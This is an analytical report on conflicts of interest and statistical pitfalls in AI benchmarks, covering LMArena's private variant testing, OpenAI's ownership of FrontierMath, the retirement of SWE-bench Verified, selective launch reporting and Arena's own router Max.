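Models sometimes misidentify their developer. Two of Nvidia's variants identified themselves as Llama because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama model, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants from Meta, but attributed a couple of them from a single answer each. The total could be off by a few, though LMArena did not contest it in its detailed reply.

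We also can't work out how large Meta's advantage was just from knowing that it tested 27 variants. Some may have been early experiments or candidates for different products, and Meta may have withdrawn some after few votes. The 20-point estimate applies only if all 27 were competing for the same place and had about 1,200 votes each.

Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing began before the period their data covers. They point to November 2024, when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and a newer Google model regained the lead on the 21st. Such quick releases would be hard without several variants ready at once. But a developer could have prepared those variants in its own laboratory, so the timing is weak evidence of private testing on Arena.

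LMArena denied giving any developer special treatment. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is a fair point about access, but Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had tested none before they began their experiments.

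However, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests the old rules had not made this clear. The accusation of a secret policy is overstated, but it is plausible that large developers in regular contact with LMArena knew about the option and many smaller ones did not.

### How large was the gain?

The original version of the paper included a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by 100 points. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objected that the simulation contained no votes. Singh and colleagues had drawn scores from a bell curve and chosen its width themselves, and the width determined the answer. The objection was correct. In the revised paper they simulate battles and calculate Bradley–Terry scores from them, and the gain from 20 variants falls to about 50 points. (One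 summary box in the revised paper still gives a gain of about 100 points, from only ten variants.)

The 50-point figure still assumes large true differences between variants. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above their average, the measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. After 3,000 votes, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about six points, so nearly all of the spread must come from true differences. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's or Google's private models, so they could not check whether the variants differed that much.

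Singh and colleagues and LMArena nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. For 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate an excess of 17.7 points, using a formula for the upper limit. The exact calculation gives about 14, and LMArena's own simulation produced 11. These results confirm both LMArena's point that 100 points is far too much for luck and Singh and colleagues' point that the error is not zero when a score first appears.

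"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a trial of private testing on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the difference was statistical noise.

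Both descriptions are accurate. With margins of error of about 20 points, two identical copies will typically score about 12 points apart, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a developer free to choose would publish the score of 1069, and most readers would see a model four places higher without thinking about the margin of error.

A second test compared two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. This gap is probably too large to be luck alone, which fits the idea that variants can differ substantially, but one pair can't establish how much they usually differ.

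### Who gets the questions

Private testing also gives developers data, because those that run a model on their own servers receive every prompt visitors send it. When Cohere had three private variants on the site instead of one, the proportion of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

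LMArena complained that the paper had put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, when the true share was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. LMArena counts both groups as open, and their shares of 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%, close to its own figure. Even with both groups counted, two companies had about as much data as all the open models combined.

This is partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On 31 January 2025, an unreleased Google model code-named "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 on 28 February. The highest share for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was six in 175, on 17 January. These were each developer's peak days, and the daily samples were small, so the rates are rough. LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often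 to give visitors a better experience, which is a sensible reason but also confirms that developers had unequal access to the data.

To measure the effect of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Arena data made up none of the first copy's training mix, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%. The widely quoted 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

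LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation measured across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations. The judge, GPT-4o, may also score some stylistic habits higher than human voters do.

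The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like questions in particular. The three copies scored between 64.4% and 66.5% on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, and the copy trained without Arena data did best. Arena data is even more useful because some questions repeat. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how often the most common questions count towards the scores, which filters out about 10% of votes. This reduces the advantage from exact repeats, but a developer can still learn what kinds of questions visitors ask.

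### Models that disappeared

Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena had quietly stopped showing most of its older models. Of the 243 public models, 205 averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, but LMArena's public code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models were inactive or retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing a model can distort the ranking if visitors' questions change afterwards. A model that is good at programming will look worse than it should if Arena retires it just before programming questions become common. Singh and colleagues showed this with four imaginary models and two types of task. When one model dropped out halfway through, the final order of all four changed. But they chose the win rates themselves and did not measure how much removals had changed the real leaderboard.

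In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and did not deny the unannounced removals, so that part of the criticism stands. The removals may have made the rankings unreliable, but nobody has demonstrated this on Arena's own data.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case involved a more basic problem. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and Arena's leaderboard included an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". People soon began asking whether the two were the same model.

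The model Meta entered was not the version people could download. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tighten its rules.

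The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed provider that tested 27 private variants before one appeared in second place. The full paper names Meta as the developer that tested 27. Meta may therefore have gained from choosing the best of many variants, as well as from tuning a model to please voters.

More votes would not have solved this problem, because even an accurate score for the experimental model could still have misled anyone who downloaded Maverick, a different model. LMArena shares some of the responsibility, since it put the experimental model on a leaderboard that was supposed to rank publicly available models. But it acted quickly once people complained, and there is no evidence that it knew about the customisation when it listed the model.

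### Arena's rules since the dispute

LMArena made several changes within months. In mid-2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated for the first time that all developers could test multiple variants before release. The company began a public list of retired models on 15 June. It also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that outsiders could reproduce the scores. It released 140,000 conversations that summer, as described in its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

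Arena has since weakened its promise to release data. The 30 April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits the company to releasing only "a fraction" of what it collects. Its undated successor, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same wording.

The rules to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case are stronger. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and must keep the model available for at least 30 days. The April policy let a developer choose the system prompt (standing instructions that shape how a model answers) for a public model under test, but the later version doesn't mention this.

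Arena has also changed how it deals with lucky scores. In its April 2025 reply, LMArena said it would label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and keep the label until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before its release. This label covers many more models, but Arena promises only to wait for "enough" fresh votes and gives no number.

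The current policy also doesn't state whether private votes still count once the label is removed. Arena can exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason in its changelog. If Arena counted only votes cast after release for every privately tested model, lucky private scores would no longer affect the rankings.

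The initial error matters more than LMArena's reply implied, because the reply's 11-point estimate assumed 3,000 votes and Arena can now list a model after 1,000. With 1,000 votes, the standard deviation of a model's score is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants will score about 22 points too high. Arena says it usually collects more than the minimum.

Singh and colleagues' two most important recommendations were to publish every private score and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Even a limit of three would leave an expected error of about eight points after 1,200 votes, so it would work best if vote counting also restarted at release.

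Arena still treats public and private tests differently. Once it starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever the result. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and Arena gives the results only to that developer. It also shares the conversations to help the developer improve the model. The policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

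Arena states in its FAQ that developers test different numbers of variants and that a code-named model reaches the leaderboard only if its maker decides to release it. But Arena doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried, and its changelog covers only public models. Someone looking at a new model's score in late 2026 therefore can't tell whether it was the only variant tested or the best of 27. Arena also has a commercial reason for discretion, because it sells private evaluations.

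## What happens when a developer funds, owns or writes the test?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and owned the problems. It also had most of the answers when it announced a record score in December 2024. There is no evidence that it trained a model on them, and its models have since done well on problems it could not see. But the public learned of OpenAI's funding only on the day it announced the record, and the safeguard that Epoch AI cited a month later was not finished. OpenAI also helped create SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and reported its own models' scores on it. Developers probably gain more from choosing which tests and settings appear in a launch announcement, which they do largely in the open.

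### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Fortune (2025) reported that the benchmark contained only "new and unpublished" problems, so that no model could have been trained on them. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

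Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which Epoch published in January 2025 after contributors and other researchers had complained, explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors.

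The contract also barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The line did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

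Many of the mathematicians had not known either. They had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, and Epoch had told them not to email problems. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to an account that The Decoder cites. Critics argued that some of the mathematicians would have refused to write problems for an AI developer, or for OpenAI in particular.

The contract does not fully excuse Epoch AI's silence. Epoch acknowledges that it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name the company, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness, especially with the people writing the problems.

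Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether it kept this promise, and a written promise would have been easier to enforce but just as hard to check. The promise also did not rule out using the problems to guide development. A developer can run each experimental version of a model on a benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score. The finished model then suits the test unusually well, even though no test question enters the training data. Picking the private variant that Arena's voters like best has a similar effect. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That is plausible, because OpenAI had not had the problems for long when it announced o3.

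### The unfinished holdout set

When the arrangement became public, Besiroglu described the holdout set as a safeguard that allowed independent checks. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a holdout set "we are developing". Epoch AI also wrote that it was still "finalizing" the set's 50 problems. The holdout set therefore provided no check on the December score when people were citing it.

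It was also weaker than it first sounded, because OpenAI was still to receive the 50 problems, though not the solutions. A company with strong mathematicians or a strong enough model could work out some of the answers itself.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. It released o3 to the public in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch published its own test, in which o3 scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* presented this as worse than OpenAI had originally stated. However, BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so OpenAI had published both scores and promoted the higher one.

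Chance is a poor explanation for the 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results. If OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, chance would typically produce a gap of about four points between two equally strong performances.

Epoch suggested three other causes, which its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* still lists. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and make repeated attempts), more computing power, or an older set of 180 problems. The older set can't be the full explanation. Even if all 180 problems were also in Epoch's 290, and o3 solved a quarter of them and none of the other 110, it would have scored about 16% on Epoch's set.

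The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested.

Contamination does not explain the gap well, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test. If o3 had memorised those solutions, it should have kept much of its advantage when Epoch ran the test. A better check is to compare one model's scores on the problems OpenAI could see with its scores on the ones it couldn't.

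### What 50 hidden problems can detect

Such a check needs enough hidden problems. If a model's true score is p and the holdout set has n problems, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true score is 25%, the measured score on a 50-problem test could easily be anywhere from 13% to 37%. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 0.061, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 percentage points either way.

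| Hidden problems | 95% margin at a true score of 25% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±19 points |
| 50 | ±12 points |
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 290 | ±5 points |

Comparing the hidden score with the visible one is even less precise, because chance affects both. With 240 visible problems and 50 hidden ones, contamination would have to add roughly 20 points to the visible score for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A holdout set of this size is large enough to detect that a model has memorised most of the answers, but probably too small to detect a gain of five or ten points.

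Epoch AI has since published a comparison of this kind for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* also gives the most precise account of what OpenAI could see. Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark, and OpenAI later commissioned Tier 4, a harder set.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI had | 290 | 28 |
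| Solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on non-held-out problems | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

On Tiers 1–3, the model scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, a difference in the direction expected from contamination. But the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the result is consistent with either no inflation or 20 points of it. On Tier 4, the model did much better on the hidden problems. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. A Tier 4 gap at least that unusual would occur by chance about 7% of the time, according to an exact test. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them hidden, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

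Testing other developers' models on the same two groups of problems would help. If models from Google and Anthropic also scored 10 points lower on the hidden problems in Tiers 1–3, that would mean the hidden problems are harder. A drop that appeared only in OpenAI's models would be much more suspicious.

### What Epoch changed

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now mentions OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on its results pages. It also discloses payments from other developers. Epoch says that xAI supplied computing credits and paid for the evaluation of Grok 4, which scored 2% on Tier 4. It says it signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and kept full editorial control.

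The holdout for Tier 4 is stronger than the first one. OpenAI has neither the statements nor the solutions of the 20 hidden problems, so its staff can't work on them in advance. (Epoch does have to send the questions to OpenAI's servers whenever it tests an OpenAI model there.)

Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmarks rely less on keeping answers secret. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, funded by a grant from Schmidt Sciences, is a set of unsolved research problems, so nobody has answers to leak. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, so AI developers may still become its customers, but it has committed to offering access on uniform terms and to no one exclusively. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses a similar design with 68 unsolved problems from a well-known collection. Models have to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a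 computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two of the problems, or 3%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the original benchmark's problems. In June, Epoch released a revised version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Ownership gave OpenAI a further advantage because, unlike its competitors, it could inspect most of the secret problems. A developer that knows which questions are broken can better judge how seriously to take a low score.

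### What the 97.6% means

The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems. Two are public, so Epoch scores models on the other 41 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 out of 41. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that the model later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

OpenAI ran the test itself and still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but that access can explain very little of this score. The old version had 20 problems hidden from OpenAI, and Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems in the revision. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to more problems, at least 13 are still hidden. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 hidden ones, which it could not have done by memorising the visible answers.

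Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. In Epoch's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the revised Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI scored well below Anthropic even though it had privileged access and Anthropic had none.

GPT-6 Astra's four-problem lead over Fable 5 is less certain than its ability to do the mathematics. If GPT-6 Astra solved everything that Fable 5 did plus four more, the models differed on only those four problems, and one of two equally good models would win all four about one time in eight. Tier 4 can't do much to separate the best models now that they solve nearly all of its problems.

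### SWE-bench Verified and its retirement

OpenAI helped choose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which it released in August 2024. It worked with the academic researchers who had created the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. Many of the faults it filtered out had made models look worse than they were, so removing them stood to raise every developer's scores.

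OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for both marketing and safety testing, which gave it opposite incentives. High scores helped to sell its models. But *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) also linked the benchmark to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Skill at software engineering was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for models that can act on their own. A high score could therefore mean more safety obligations, which gives a developer some reason to prefer a low one. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because a company can use different settings for its marketing and its safety tests.

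In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and told other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious problems in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one case the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the fault correctly and still fail.

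Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized about each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so given only a task's identification number. The audit is more credible because it found contamination in OpenAI's own model as well as its competitors'. However, the method can't measure how much contamination raised each model's score, so we don't know whether it changed their ranking.

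OpenAI later also withdrew support for the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best model passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Memorised answers, lucky guesses and mistakes in the audit may explain the rest of the gap.

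Developers sometimes reported scores that they had reason to doubt. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI reported a SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic attached a similar footnote to its scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies deserve some credit for the footnotes, but a buyer may see only the score in a sales presentation.

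### Choosing tests and settings for a launch

A developer that tests a model on 60 benchmarks and publishes only the best 30 results gives a misleading picture, even if those results are accurate, because readers can't see the other 30. This selective reporting can also happen within a single benchmark. For example, a developer can leave out some tasks, try several settings and report only the best result, or compare its model only with rivals that do worse.

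Leaving out even a few tasks can make a meaningful difference to a score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. There can be a good technical reason for this. Epoch itself uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own computers. But if GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would have been about 71.5% instead of the reported 74.9%, and the gap between leading models is often smaller than that difference.

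Test settings can change a model's score considerably. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promoted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models cope with unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that runs the model and controls what it can remember. EconoTimes (2026) reports that ARC Prize also recorded 99.9% with a different harness, so the higher score is genuine.

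OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that its harness changed two settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the changes better match real use and were not aimed at this test. That may well be right, and customers do care how a model performs with good software around it. But the table places the 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, with no note on how Claude's score was obtained. Readers can't tell how much of the 70-point gap comes from the model rather than the harness.

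OpenAI also states that the scores in its table are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that lets users choose how long a model thinks, and thinking longer does not always improve the result. Because the table takes the best result for each test, there may be no single setting that achieves all the scores. Taking the best result also lets luck raise the scores somewhat, as picking the best of several Arena variants does.

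OpenAI labels eight rows of the table as internal tests, and GPT-6 Astra comes first in all eight. Four of them compare it only with an older OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra's results on outside tests are more mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 beats it by 4.5 points on a general index from Artificial Analysis and by nearly eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A company will naturally build tests for the skills it is trying to improve, so this pattern doesn't prove bias, but outsiders have no way to check whether the internal tests are fair.

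OpenAI published those defeats, so it was not hiding every unfavourable result. But its table of scores on Artificial Analysis's coding index, which lists GPT-6 Astra (67.0), Claude Fable 5 (67.2) and Claude Opus 5 (68.1), leaves Claude Fable 5.1's score blank. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Fable 5.1 first with 70. OpenAI may not have had that figure when it prepared the table. It nevertheless called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Fable 5.1 also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's combined measure of programming tests, by 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

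A developer that owns a test can stop reporting its results without explaining why. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had cited GDPval as an example of good test design because experts write its tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. The company may have found a fault in the test, run out of time or disliked the score.

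Other developers besides OpenAI do this too. Ganhotra found that Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 included an internal programming test that compared the model only with its predecessor, and that the coding company Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench. OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, before reporting its models' scores.

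Scorekeepers can help publicise a launch without changing any score. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls GPT-6 Astra the best model the foundation has tested, and Greg Burnham of Epoch, who describes its release as the end of one era and the start of another. Both may be sincere, and both organisations also published less flattering results. But being quoted in a launch announcement gives a scorekeeper publicity it would be less likely to get after a poor result.

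### The case for tests built by developers

Good tests are expensive. SWE-bench Verified required three reviews for each of 1,699 tasks, or about 5,100 in total. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers checked each of 286 suspicious tasks, which took another 1,430 reviews. Few university groups could pay for that much skilled work. Without OpenAI's money, Epoch might have produced FrontierMath later or made it much smaller.

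Developers also have access to evidence that outsiders don't. OpenAI could run o3 64 times on every task to see which ones it kept failing. It could also read GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which included a detail from a software project's release notes that the task did not supply. This was one of the first signs of contamination. An outside group that saw only the final patches might have attributed the model's success to skill.

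A developer also has honest reasons to want a good test. It needs to know whether an expensive training run worked, and a contaminated benchmark would mislead its own researchers. This argument is fairly strong for internal tests but weaker for published scores, because a developer can keep accurate results for its engineers and show customers more flattering ones.

Developers' expertise and money are good reasons to let them fund tests and help write them. A developer can do both without having exclusive access to the answers, hiding that it paid, or waiting to see the scores before deciding which to publish. OpenAI could have funded the same 300 FrontierMath problems, announced this on the first day and left all the solutions with Epoch. It would have lost the ability to run the full test itself whenever it liked, which is useful for developing models and was probably part of what it was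 paying for.

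## What happens when the scorekeeper enters its own contest?

In February 2026 Arena announced that one of its own products, Max, had come first on its leaderboard. It had trained Max on its voters' past choices and tested several versions under code names. Nothing Arena has published shows that it made an exception to its rules for Max or timed the announcement to avoid a rival, but outsiders can't rule this out. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, also enters dozens of its own bots in its contest, but this is easier to defend because they serve mainly as a baseline for judging everyone else's bots.

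### How a router can come first

Max is a router, a program that predicts which model will answer each prompt best and sends the prompt to that model. Arena trained it on more than five million votes. A router can outrank every model it uses because models have different strengths. If one model is better at mathematics and another at fiction, a router that sends each question to the stronger model will beat both on a mixture of questions.

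The method probably comes from research that Arena's founders did at Berkeley. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict how 130 models would compare on any given prompt:

chance that B beats A on prompt z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_B(z) − θ_A(z))))

Here θ_A(z) and θ_B(z) are the two models' scores on that prompt. This is Arena's usual formula on a different scale, except that the scores now depend on the prompt. With no limit on cost, the router picks the model with the highest predicted score. Frick and colleagues proved that, if the formula holds for every prompt, a router trying to win as many comparisons as possible makes the same choices as one trying to reach the highest possible place on the leaderboard. Their method can also estimate a router's leaderboard score before anyone votes on it.

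Frick and colleagues tried four sizes of router on the live site in January 2025, collecting 8,616 votes. All four beat the best single model they could use, an experimental Gemini model that scored 1364. The top router scored 1389, and the paper's abstract reports that it took first place. It was the second smallest of the four, although larger routers generally did better, and they acknowledge that chance could explain its extra margin. If the votes were evenly split, the best of four equally good routers would score about eight points too high, which would still leave most of the 25-point lead.

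The largest router also beat each individual model in a smaller group on LiveBench, which grades answers by objective criteria. The gain from routing therefore seems real and not limited to Arena's voters.

### Announced as first, but not listed

Arena tested the basic version of Max in anonymous battles under the code name "theta-hat", the paper's symbol for a trained predictor. It scored 1500, and Arena announced that it ranked first overall and in all major categories, including coding and mathematics. A faster version, "arcstride", scored 1495 and started answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model.

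Arena made the faster version of Max the default in direct chat, where a visitor talks to one model at a time, so most people would not use the version with the headline score. Arena disclosed both scores, and the five-point gap between them is too small to matter much.

It is harder to tell what happened to the first place. Arena's leaderboard changelog has no entry for Max or either code name. Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings* (2026), an automated copy of the leaderboard from 11 February, lists two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 and 1503, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 1486. Max would have been third with 1500 points, but it is not listed. It is also missing from the top 15 in the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November.

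Keeping its own product off the ranking is a reasonable policy, but Arena had already used Max's rank to advertise it. Nine days after the launch, an Arena help page (2026) listed Max as available only in direct chat, so Max had little chance to collect the fresh votes that Arena requires before it removes a score's "preliminary" label.

In May 2026 Arena extended Max to search, images and web design, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena now compares Max only with its "routing set", the models Max could choose from when Arena last trained and evaluated it. Max leads this group in every category it covers except two kinds of image editing, where it comes second.

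The comparison is a fair test of whether routing improves on the available models, but customers can't use it to judge whether Max is better than a model released last week. Some of the leads are tiny. In the image interpretation category, Max was three points ahead of the best model, which means winning about 50.4% of comparisons. It was also more than 20 seconds faster, which many users would probably notice more than the three-point lead.

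### What Arena could do that other entrants couldn't

Arena trained Max on votes from the same community that later judged it, and other developers get only part of those votes. This is a considerable advantage, since training on Arena conversations more than doubled a small Cohere model's win rate on Arena-style questions. Arena also ran Max on a range of fixed benchmarks, and it did about as well as the top models. That fits a product tuned to Arena's voters, though Arena says it did not optimise Max for those tests.

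Max is no longer the only example. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had used five million votes to retrain FLUX.2-dev, an image model from another developer, and that the retrained model reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. Such research can help the whole field. But if Arena sold this training to developers, it would have the same conflict of interest as Scale AI.

Arena also made at least seven attempts, counting theta-hat and the six experimental fast versions of Max it launched in December 2025. By the same calculation that applies to any private testing, the best of seven equally good versions with 1,200 votes each would score about 14 points too high. Theta-hat's lead over Gemini 3 Pro was also about 14 points, based on Gemini's score from a week later. Luck probably had a smaller effect than this, because Arena built the six fast versions to explore different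 trade-offs between speed and quality, and they were not all competing for first place.

It is unclear whether Arena had more attempts than a developer could get. In 2025, LMArena limited developers' variants only by capacity, but Arena decides how much capacity there is and can test another version of Max without asking anyone.

The timing suited Arena, which announced Max on 4 February and added Claude Opus 4.6 to the text leaderboard on 6 February. A week later, Arena would have found it harder to call Max "first", although the scores' margins of error overlapped. A later Max could also have used Opus 4.6 and overtaken it. Arena may have had early votes on Opus 4.6 from private testing, but its published material doesn't show whether it did or whether they affected the date. For the newer comparisons, Arena openly chooses the date, because it decides when to retrain Max.

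Arena's control of the rules is the hardest advantage to assess. An earlier LMArena policy required providers of services built on other companies' models to disclose those models and keep the service unchanged while it was on the leaderboard. LMArena would label such entries "third-party". Max would have had trouble meeting the requirement to stay unchanged, because Arena updates it periodically. The April 2026 policy has no such rule, and no rule about Arena's own entries. Nothing suggests that Arena dropped the old rule to benefit Max.

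On 13 January 2026, between the December tests and the launch, Arena also changed how it filters votes. It reported only minimal changes to the rankings. The scoring code is public, so anyone can check the method, but outsiders would need all the votes to check the effect on a particular model.

Blind voting rules out one kind of favouritism. Visitors who voted for theta-hat had no obvious way of knowing it belonged to Arena, so loyalty to the site can't explain its score.

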